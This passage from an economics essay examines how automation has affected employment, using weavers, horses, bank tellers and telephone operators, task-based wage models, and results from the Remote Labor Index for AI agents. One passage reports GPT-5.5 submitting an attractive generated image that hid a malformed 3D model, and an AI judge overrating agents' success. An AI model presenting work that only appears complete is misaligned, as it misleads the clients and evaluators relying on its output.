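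3. Higher earnings increased the saving from any machine that could replace a weaver.
4. Inventors could therefore sell power looms that were too crude to be worth using when weavers were cheap.
5. As power looms spread, the weavers' skill lost its value and many of them fell into poverty.

In the second step, weaving was a *bottleneck task*, a task that output depends on and that machines cannot yet do well enough. This raised weavers' pay, but it also made removing the bottleneck more profitable.

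Economic historians usually estimate that Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton in the 1820s and just over 40,000 in 1850. Over roughly the same period, employment in cotton factories grew from about 125,000 to about 330,000. These figures are rough because weavers worked at home and nobody counted them systematically. They imply that factory growth offset the loss of some 200,000 hand-loom jobs, so the industry employed about as many people in 1850 as in 1820, although it used nearly five times as much raw cotton.

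The new weaving jobs mostly went to people other than the hand-loom weavers. Mill owners hired largely women and young people to mind the power looms, while many of the older weavers stayed at home and worked longer hours for less pay. Unlike seamstresses, who used sewing machines themselves, these weavers had to compete with the power looms.

The power loom was only partly to blame for the hand weavers' decline. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785, yet the number of hand weavers kept growing for about forty years. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and weavers' earnings had already fallen a long way by then. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade after its best years had passed. Hand weaving was already badly paid when the power loom made it unviable.

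### Horses

Horse numbers also grew during the first decades of mechanised transport. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an essay by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Railways replaced the stagecoach over long distances, but horses still carried goods to and from the stations. Lowrey gives a still higher figure for 1915, so the number kept growing for some years after cars went on sale.

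The internal combustion engine could also do the local haulage and the ploughing. By 1960 the United States had only three million horses. Transport did not shrink as the number of horses fell. Motor vehicle registrations rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 74 million in 1960. Demand for transport may have been highly elastic, but that did not sustain demand for horses once engines could do nearly all of their work more cheaply. In terms of the Hicks–Allen condition, the elasticity of substitution between horses and engines had become very high.

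Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the human role in production would diminish as the horse's role in farming had. A year earlier, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2016), he argued that computers would affect workers differently from earlier machines. Those machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system", starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to complex ones.

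Leontief (1979) had already used horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, which divides total output by the number of workers. Suppose a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace nine of its ten horses. The harvest per horse rises tenfold, but the remaining horse is no stronger and the farmer has no reason to buy another. Output per worker can rise in the same way when software takes over most of an occupation's tasks. A rise in output per worker therefore does not show that AI has made the workers themselves more productive, which is the first of Brynjolfsson's conditions.

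Many economists reject Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, partly because what he feared has not happened. American unemployment was above 10 per cent in 1982 and has nearly always been lower since, and typical real wages have not fallen. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the number of horses was also still growing steadily in 1900, after sixty years of railways.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people differ from horses in economically important ways. People want some services from other people, and they can own the machines that replace them. They can also vote, and Leontief had joked that horses with votes might have persuaded Congress to pay for their keep. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses. But owning shares and voting for benefits would protect only their incomes, so demand for their work would depend on the preference for human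 service.

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, also objects to the analogy and points out that the AI executives who predict that AI will replace workers may not be a representative sample. This is a reason to discount their forecasts, but it does not affect Leontief's argument, which he made long before these executives were selling AI products.

The comparison with horses is misleading about population in particular. Owners kept a horse only while its work was worth more than its feed and stabling, and breeders produced fewer horses when demand fell. The number of people does not depend on employers' demand for them. If machines did to human work what engines did to horses' work, wages would fall or unemployment would rise, but the population would not shrink as the horse population did.

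### Bank tellers and cash machines

People have used bank tellers to support opposite conclusions about automation. In 2011 President Barack Obama mentioned cash machines as a reason businesses needed fewer workers. Bessen then collected scattered data and found that the number of tellers had held steady or risen slightly as the machines spread (Conversable Economist, 2015). Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, uses this history to question predictions of permanent job losses, and describes AI as still in "an ATM phase".

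*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) brought this history to the banking trade press. In a version that the investment firm Finch Capital reproduces, cash machines reduced the number of tellers in the average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to win customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. On this account, the extra branches made up for having fewer tellers in each.

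A 43 per cent increase in branches does not quite offset a fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13. Banks would need 54 per cent more branches to employ the same number of tellers, and with 43 per cent more they would employ 7 per cent fewer.

A larger problem is that the figures appear to come from Hannan and Hanweck's *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008), which covers all branch employees, including managers and loan officers, not just tellers. It estimates that an average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees in 1988 and a little over 13 in 2004.

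Hannan and Hanweck also found that much of the growth in bank branches was a transfer from savings associations to commercial banks. Commercial banks had 39 per cent more branches in 2006 than in 1988, but savings associations closed many of theirs, often because a bank had bought them, so the combined total rose by only 12 per cent. The population grew by 21 per cent between 1988 and 2005, so the number of branches per person fell.

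The number of American bank tellers kept growing as cash machines spread, but much more slowly than before. The Ford School at the University of Michigan gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970. According to econlife (2015), there were 500,000 in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000. These figures imply that teller employment grew by about 3.5 per cent a year before 1985 and 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. Total American employment rose by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, five times as fast as teller employment. The two sources may count tellers differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a slowdown.

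Employment in banking as a whole did worse, and the Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) reported that it had dropped considerably over the previous decade even though the industry had grown strongly. If tellers kept their jobs while branches lost a third of their staff, either other branch employees must have borne most of the cuts, or tellers must have found work in places that Hannan and Hanweck's figures leave out, such as credit unions. Nobody seems to have established which explanation is correct.

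Three separate changes affected tellers over these decades.

| Change | Staff in each branch | Number of branches |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | Fewer | Probably more, since each branch cost less to run |
| End of legal limits on branching | Little direct effect | More |
| Online and mobile banking | Fewer | Fewer |

Hannan and Hanweck's evidence is clearest on the effect of lifting state limits on branching. Many states had restricted how many branches a bank could open, or where. Across more than 2,000 local markets between 1988 and 2004, markets had more branches once their state had lifted these restrictions. In Illinois, which had once had strict limits, the number of banking offices grew by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006, while the number of commercial bank offices in the country as a whole grew by 27 per cent. Markets with higher incomes or worse traffic also had more branches.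 Banks would have opened many of these branches without cash machines.

The effect of cash machines is harder to establish. Hannan and Hanweck thought technology was the main reason branches shrank, and that cash machines might have made it profitable to run many small branches instead of a few large ones. They could not test this because they had no direct measure of the technology. They found that markets with unusually fast growth in branches also had unusually large reductions in staff per branch. That fits the popular account, but it also fits a simpler one in which banks opened small counters in supermarkets.

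Online banking affected tellers differently because it reduced the demand for branches. Customers still have reasons to visit a branch with a cash machine in its lobby, but they may have none once they can deposit a cheque by photographing it. The Richmond Fed describes the same sequence, in which deregulation allowed branches to expand for a long time before they declined in the digital era. In terms of Bessen's model of demand, online banking was a close substitute for the branch and was improving quickly.

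The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13 per cent. It attributes the earlier growth to new branches and the decline to online banking and more capable machines. The size of the fall so far is uncertain because estimates for 2010 differ. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a drop of nearly 30 per cent since 2010, which implies somewhat under 500,000 tellers that year, while the Ford School gives about 600,000. On either figure, the growth in teller jobs that accompanied ATMs ended more than a decade ago. Banks are still expected to fill about 26,800 teller openings a year because so many tellers leave or retire, so most of the decline can happen without layoffs.

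Even in the good years, the gains did not necessarily go to tellers. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that new technology and restructuring raised the earnings of college-educated staff. The effect on tellers depended on how each bank's managers chose to reorganise the work.

### Telephone operators

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By the 1920s Americans were making more than 65 million calls a day, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. About half of its workers were operators. Mechanical switching then let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial.

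AT&T automated its telephone exchanges mainly because demand grew. Each new subscriber to a network of a thousand telephones adds a thousand possible connections, so switchboards in large cities became more complicated and calls had to pass through more operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took so long to adopt automatic switching, a nineteenth-century invention. The machines compared badly with operators on cost and quality until the network had grown and manual switching had become expensive. As with hand weaving, rising demand for the work made it more profitable to replace the workers.

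National census figures in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) show that the dial telephone did not eliminate telephone operating as an occupation at once.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Share who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
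| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

By 1930, 32 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, but the industry employed a third more operators than in 1920 because the network was growing fast. By 1940, 60 per cent had dials, and the industry had lost 16 per cent of its operators. Hotels, hospitals and large firms had meanwhile hired more operators for their private switchboards, so the number of operators across all industries fell by only 5 per cent.

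Employment changed much more for young women, who had held most of these jobs, than it did on average. The number of young women working as operators in the telephone industry fell from about 108,000 in 1930 to about 42,000 in 1940, while the number of other operators rose by nearly half. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed people, and companies gave this more complicated work to experienced staff. Machines now connected local calls without an operator, so growth in those calls no longer created work for operators.

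Feigenbaum and Gross could measure the effects because cities switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, changed in 1939. The researchers found the dates in company archives and in more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

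Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, argues that this estimate is less robust than it seemed. The number of operators was already growing faster in cities that were about to switch than in other cities. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for each city's population in the same census year, which hid part of this difference because growing cities gain both residents and operators. The published result would survive if the two groups of cities diverged after the switch by up to 2.15 times as much as they had before it. With population and employment measured in 1910 instead, that limit falls to 0.70 times.

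Arora still concludes that automation reduced the number of operators. This is also to be expected, because an automatic exchange does not need anyone to plug in wires, and AT&T's engineers had forecast cuts of up to 80 per cent in large cities.

Individual operators were harder to trace because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. In more than 27,000 cases, they could find an operator again ten years later. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

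Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third from the rate at which they would otherwise have stayed. Among those over 25, the chance of having any job fell by about 7 points. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year anyway, so these averages would probably have been worse in a trade where people expected to stay for life.

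A 1933 government survey found that, of 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. The other 27 had done neither. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch to dial did much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change. Among those who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share employed as waitresses rose by 0.8. Their occupations paid about 1 per cent less on average. Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial service did little for productivity, and that much of the secretarial growth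 came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of all young women in a city. Their overall employment rate rose by an estimated 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. This estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall as large as the original loss at the usual 5 per cent level, though such a fall is unlikely. Employment also seems to have recovered less well in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, so the adjustment was not automatic, even with a large and growing demand for office workers.

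### Demand, the need for people, and who gained

| Case | Was demand elastic? | Did people or horses remain necessary? | Did the gains reach the same workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | No | Yes, in much smaller numbers | For most, only as consumers of cheaper food |
| Hand-loom weavers | Probably, for cloth | In the mills, but not at hand looms | Yes in the 1790s, no afterwards |
| Horses | Probably, for transport | Yes with railways, hardly at all with engines | No |
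| Bank tellers | Unclear, since the law changed at the same time | Yes, until customers stopped needing branches | Some did, depending on the bank |
| Telephone operators | Unclear, though the network grew fast | Not for local calls | No, though younger women found other work |

None of these cases has a lasting yes to all three questions, but writers on automation remember them because they were dramatic, so they are little evidence of how often mechanisation ends badly for workers. They are more useful for telling the conditions apart. Farm workers lost out although farms still needed people, and horses lost out although transport boomed. Hand-loom weavers lost out in a growing industry that still needed weavers, but different ones.

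Mechanisation can increase demand for a kind of labour for decades before a later machine replaces it. The spinning machine increased demand for hand weavers, and the railway increased demand for horses, because each created more work that only they could do at the time. Later machines took over that work. The gains lasted about 20 years for weavers' earnings and about 75 years for the number of horses. Rising employment in an occupation that uses AI could also be temporary, lasting until machines can do the remaining tasks.

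## Which tasks stay with people when AI does part of a job

Extra demand creates jobs only if somebody has to work on the extra output. After a city's telephones switched to dial, extra local calls created no work for operators, however elastic demand was.

How much employment grows with demand depends on the labour needed for each additional unit, which can be far below the average. Suppose a company sells legal advice from an AI model and employs 50 people to maintain the service. If it gains ten times as many customers, it may still need only about 50 people, because advising one more customer takes none of their time. But a law firm whose lawyers read every document before it goes out needs more lawyers as orders grow, even if reading a document takes a tenth of the time that drafting it used to take.

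### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a list of tasks, with firms giving each task to the workers or machines that can do it most cheaply. Automation takes some tasks away from a group of workers (the *displacement effect*), but it also lowers costs, which increases output and raises demand for the tasks they keep (the *productivity effect*). Technology can also create *new tasks* in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, advances in X-ray technology made radiology a major occupation, and smartphones made new kinds of delivery work possible.

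Acemoglu and colleagues derive a simple formula for the case where no other group competes for the same tasks. The number of workers is fixed, so any change in demand for them appears in their wage:

change in wage = (growth in output − tasks lost + new tasks gained) / *λ*

All the changes are percentages, and *λ* measures how readily firms substitute one task for another. The formula leaves out a small correction for growth in the total number of tasks. If *λ* is 0.5, machines take over 3 per cent of a group's tasks, and output grows by 1 per cent, the group's wage falls by 4 per cent. New tasks equal to 2 per cent of the old ones would return the wage to its original level.

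Average wages across the economy still rise in this model, because firms automate only when it lowers their costs. This result assumes that markets are competitive and that machines don't become more expensive as firms use more of them. Even then, wages fall for the group that lost its tasks if the automation is so-so, meaning that it lowers costs only slightly.

A tool that makes people better at a task they already do can also lower their pay. If demand for drilling is inelastic, a better drill makes drilling cheap, and most of the benefit goes to workers who do other things. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to using "augmenting" to mean "good for workers".

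They estimated these effects for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex and similar characteristics, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. If these effects are proportional, a group that loses 10 per cent of its tasks needs about 3 per cent in new tasks to recover its hours, but about 14 per cent to recover its relative wage.

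The estimates compare groups with one another, so they miss any productivity effect that helped every group equally and can't show whether automation raised or lowered employment overall. They do suggest that new tasks have mattered a great deal. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

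### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automating one task does not change how well people do the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs where automating one task affects how well people do the rest. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. One bad component can ruin a whole product, so Kremer multiplied the components' qualities instead of adding them.

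Imas works through a simple version of the model:

1. A job has *n* tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities.
2. A worker has *h* hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it.
3. The tasks are equally important, so the worker spends *h*/*n* hours on each.
4. Machines take over *k* of the tasks and do each of them at quality *θ*.
5. The worker now has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each remaining task, and does it better.

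Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time the *focus* mechanism. For example, a lawyer might split an eight-hour day equally between research, drafting, negotiation and advising a client. A task has a quality of 1 when the lawyer spends two hours on it. The output column below shows output if machines do their tasks exactly as well as the lawyer used to.

| Tasks done by machines | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Machine quality that would keep output at 1 |
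|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Output can stay at least as high as before even if a machine drafts less than half as well as the lawyer, because the lawyer puts the freed time into the other three tasks. The last column follows from the general condition that output rises if *θ*, as a multiple of the worker's original quality, exceeds ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

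The last row matters most for employment. If machines do three tasks and then take over the fourth at the lawyer's original standard, output drops from 4 to 1. To replace the lawyer without reducing output, a machine would have to do the fourth task at four times that standard, because the lawyer can now spend the whole day on it.

Labour income can therefore rise while machines take over most of a job. Suppose machines improve equally at all four tasks, including the one the lawyer still does. The lawyer adds 3 units of output to what machines could produce alone when their quality is 1, 16 units when it is 2, 27 when it is 3, and none when it is 4. One of Imas's readers predicted the same pattern for office workers, who would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

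Pay need not follow this path exactly. In an essay for EIG, Gans warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm's option of employing no one also improves.

Firms may also adopt automation in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task can keep a worker good at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then has little effect on output, while automating the rest has a much larger effect.

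### Why average exposure can mislead

If AI can do three of the lawyer's four tasks, the job scores 75 per cent on an exposure index. The lawyer in the example still works eight hours a day, so the score is not the share of the job that disappears. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up the exposed tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks in a job depend on each other.

Many exposure scores do not measure automation. In the best-known study, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it. Imas notes that the study found about 19 per cent of American workers might see half or more of their tasks affected, which is compatible with all of them keeping their jobs.

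How far the index overstates displacement depends on whether clients value the better service and pay for it. If they do, the lawyer's whole day remains useful. If they are content with the original standard, the lawyer can finish the remaining task in two hours, so the firm needs a quarter as many lawyers for the same number of cases, and the index is right. Even when clients want the better service, the firm hires additional lawyers only if demand is elastic enough to meet the threshold derived earlier.

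Assuming that quality grows in proportion to time also tends to overstate the gain in output. If quality grew only with the square root of time, output with three automated tasks would double instead of quadrupling. The focus mechanism has no effect on tasks where extra care makes no difference, such as entering an address correctly.

Employers must also keep the remaining tasks together in one job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, describes a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a technical specialist checks the software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and checking in one broad job or give them to two specialists. Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, because someone else can then easily work from its output. Automation tends to widen jobs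 in the middle of the hierarchy when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context.

An average across tasks can also understate the risk to employment, especially in a job with few tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The expense tool affects a small part of the job and frees time for the rest, so demand for economists may fall only slightly or even rise.

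*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how the number of tasks in a job affects the chance that machines can do all of them. If machines can do a share *β* of the set of all tasks, and a job consists of *τ* core tasks drawn independently from that set, the chance is *β*^*τ*.

| Share of all tasks that machines can do | Job with 2 core tasks | Job with 10 | Job with 20 |
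|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | About 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

If a machine's ability to do one task is independent of its ability to do the others, jobs with many tasks are safe for a long time and then become vulnerable quickly. But tasks in the same job tend to resemble one another, so assuming independence makes these jobs look safer than they are. In the extreme case, where machines can do either all of a job's tasks or none, a job with 20 tasks is no safer than a job with one.

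In the same model, pay can be a poor warning of job losses. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs that people fill shrink at the same rate, so an occupation could lose most of its workers without average income falling in the remaining jobs.

Counting tasks also ignores how much work each case takes. Suppose AI handles 90 per cent of insurance claims without help, but the other 10 per cent used to take half of the staff's time. The firm then saves at most half of the labour. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes this point about automated reviews inside organisations, where a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the exceptions take. If the exceptions take less work than average, the firm saves more labour than the success rate suggests.

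### Getting better at a task instead of handing it over

AI often speeds up a task without taking it over. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, the worker then spends more of the day on that task if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, and less if it is below 1. This elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another within the job. It differs from the elasticity in the Hicks–Allen condition, which is between labour and machines.

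Suppose a job has two equally important tasks, the worker can switch effort between them moderately easily, and the worker doubles in skill at one of them. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 2, the share of time spent on that task rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls to about 44 per cent. A consultant who can win clients through either written reports or meetings might write more when given a better writing tool, whereas a surgeon who gets faster at paperwork has no reason to do more of it.

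In the lawyer's job, the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. A tool that doubled the lawyer's skill at drafting would improve the output, but the lawyer would still spend two hours on each task. This division of time changes only when a machine takes over a task completely.

The O-ring example also assumes that workers can use all the time AI frees, but they have to spend time instructing the AI and checking its work. *The Directions of Technical Change* includes this supervision in the worker's time budget. A tool is worth using only if it produces more value per hour of supervision than the worker could produce in an hour alone. Once a tool is capable enough to pass that threshold, the worker hands over some of the work, and above a second, higher threshold, the worker spends the whole day supervising.

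The exception is a job with an extreme bottleneck task, one the tool cannot do at all. The worker keeps that task however capable the tool becomes at the others. This protects the worker only as long as the tool can do none of the task and no other tool can do it.

### Removing easy tasks and removing expert tasks

Which tasks machines take over can matter more than how many. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks, and that people who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

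When software removes the easy tasks from a job, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can do what is left. The accounting and inventory clerks described earlier fit this pattern. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Many more people then became drivers, for lower pay.

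To test this, Autor and Thompson compared old and new official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise from the words in the descriptions, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use more rare words specific to a field. The measure predicts wages well across occupations. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, wages rose and employment fell, relative to the average.

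The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for workers, and a change in expertise as a change in the supply of people who qualify.

Another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that higher productivity met all the demand there was. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, although they assume in their model that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is above 1. Figures for a single occupation cannot show whether employment fell because too few people were qualified or because there was too little work. Employment of inventory clerks and taxi drivers may have grown partly because entry requirements fell, so the growth is not necessarily a simple Jevons effect. The lower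 requirements made the work cheaper at the expense of people who had already acquired the skill.

Autor and Thompson's result also qualifies the O-ring model. A lawyer who spends all day on one task because AI does the rest gains if few others can do that task well. If the remaining task is collecting signatures, competition from people without a law degree will keep the pay low.

### The record of complete automation

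Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen found only one example among the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 disappeared because demand for their services fell, as with boarding-house keepers. Five became technologically obsolete, including telegraph operators.

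Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, argues that the difference between mostly and completely automating an occupation can be critical. In the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. He also cites a 2013 study in which researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. None had disappeared by 2016, though three years is a short time in which to test that judgement.

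The count of 271 is only limited reassurance, because an occupation counts as surviving if anybody still does the job, even if it has lost 95 per cent of its workers. Telegraph operators don't count as lost to automation, because the telephone and other technologies made their service obsolete, but they still lost their jobs. Work can also move between occupations. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers compose their own pages in the 1980s, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters.

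Twentieth-century machines also had narrow functions, so when growing demand or new technology created a new task, people did it for years or decades until somebody built a machine for it. AI models are much more general, and a firm may be able to assign a new task to one by writing instructions.

A central assumption of the task model is that new tasks go to people. Acemoglu and colleagues define new tasks as ones that firms prefer to give to people at current wages. They note that technology can also create new tasks for machines, but leave these out because they mattered less for past changes in wages. If AI could do most new tasks as soon as they appeared, the third term in the wage formula would shrink towards zero. Workers would then depend on the productivity effect and on whichever old tasks they kept.

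### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The most direct evidence on whether AI can complete whole pieces of paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025). The index contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

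The best agent achieved a rate of 2.5 per cent when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November, more than sixteen times the best rate about thirteen months earlier.

The index scores complete projects, so it comes closer to measuring full automation than an exposure score does. An animation with excellent drawings and a badly synchronised voice can fail, as it would under the O-ring model. But a failed project could need ten minutes of correction or a fresh start, so a rate of 41.3 per cent does not mean that people must still do 58.7 per cent of the labour.

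In the July results, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer, so a project's length did not keep it with people. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but failed at tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

The cost of the agents also matters. In July, the researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, while the average project was worth $600. A client who tried it on every project and used the full allowance would have paid about $950 per acceptable result, more than a freelancer charged. At the November success rate, the same allowance would come to about $360 per acceptable result. Actual spending may have differed, and neither figure includes the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

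Checking AI work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its ratings of earlier models matched people's. For two newer models, the judge estimated success rates of 17.9 and 18.8 per cent, whereas human evaluators found 6.3 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The underlying 3D model was malformed, but a judge had to open it in the right software to notice.

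Checking AI's work is a new task that AI has created, so it is a small test of whether people or AI take on such tasks. AI took on part of it immediately. The researchers had a second AI agent criticise each piece of work before submission, which improved the results. People still had to make the final judgement, and the value of the rest depended on it.

The index covers only jobs that freelancers can do at a computer from a written brief and deliver as files, which excludes care, construction and cooking. It does not test whether an agent can win a client, work out what a vague client wants, manage colleagues or take responsibility for a mistake two years later. Its projects are also kinds of work that clients already commission, so it offers only indirect evidence about tasks that do not exist yet.

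### Whether human bottlenecks will last

Some tasks may stay with people for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI's work, such as accountability. A client or court may insist on a person who can lose a licence for negligence, which is not a meaningful penalty for software. But a company can accept liability for its AI and buy insurance, as manufacturers do for other products.

Plumbers and nurses have to be physically present, which protects their jobs from software but not from robots. Imas argues that the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks are in more danger than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A long-haul driver's job consists mainly of one task, and companies already run driverless trucks commercially on some routes. Many warehouse jobs are similarly narrow.

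Customers may prefer to have a person do some tasks. Where human attention is the product, as in some teaching and therapy, each unit of output requires a minimum amount of labour. This is probably the most durable bottleneck, but it also keeps the price from falling much, so any growth in these jobs would have to come from higher incomes or changing tastes rather than from a Jevons effect. The preference for people can also weaken. Automatic lifts existed by 1900, but passengers took about five decades to feel comfortable in them.

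A law can reserve a task for people for as long as legislators want, but it may protect only some workers. In Gans's model of how firms bundle tasks, a rule that keeps a senior job intact can save that job while eliminating the junior job whose task was automated. For example, a rule reserving legal advice for qualified lawyers could save their jobs but eliminate those of paralegals.

Lists of tasks may also miss much of what people do. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that the radiology workforce was growing even though he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. He suspected that most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks and automated one task at a time, and that the idea seems plausible mainly for jobs we don't understand. This is a good reason to distrust predictions based on task lists.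 It is weaker evidence that the unlisted work will stay with people, because hospitals adopt technology slowly and an AI agent that carries out whole projects does not need a task list.

The main argument against lasting bottlenecks is that they attract investment. Imas compares two firms that could each automate one more task for $10 million. The first saves only some of a worker's time because 19 other tasks still need a person, while the second saves the entire wage because it is automating the last task. High earnings for hand weavers similarly encouraged the development of the power loom. This incentive applies to tasks that are merely difficult to automate, but it is much weaker where customers want a person or the law requires one.

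Bottlenecks of the second kind will probably preserve some human work in many occupations, even if AI becomes better than people at everything else. The number of people employed to do this work depends on how many hours it takes. A therapy session may still take the therapist an hour, while a lawyer who only has to approve a contract may need a minute.

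## What has happened to employment in occupations that use AI

Nearly two more years of data now bear on Brynjolfsson's suggestion that AI might be raising the number of coders, translators and radiologists. Because these occupations can also grow for other reasons, such as an ageing population or cheap credit, a Jevons effect on employment requires four things to happen in the same market:

1. AI makes the service cheaper, or better at the same price.
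2. Customers buy more of it.
3. The people who provide it work more hours in total.
4. Their hours grow by more than they would have grown without AI.

It is hard to establish whether AI has raised or lowered employment in an occupation, because nobody can observe the same market without AI. Suppose the number of developers grows by 2 per cent a year. If it would have grown by 4 per cent without AI, then AI has reduced employment even though the occupation is growing. If it would have stayed level, AI has created jobs. Researchers therefore compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Most of these studies measure employment but not prices or output, so they can suggest that AI has changed the number of jobs, but not that cheaper output was the reason.

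### Software developers

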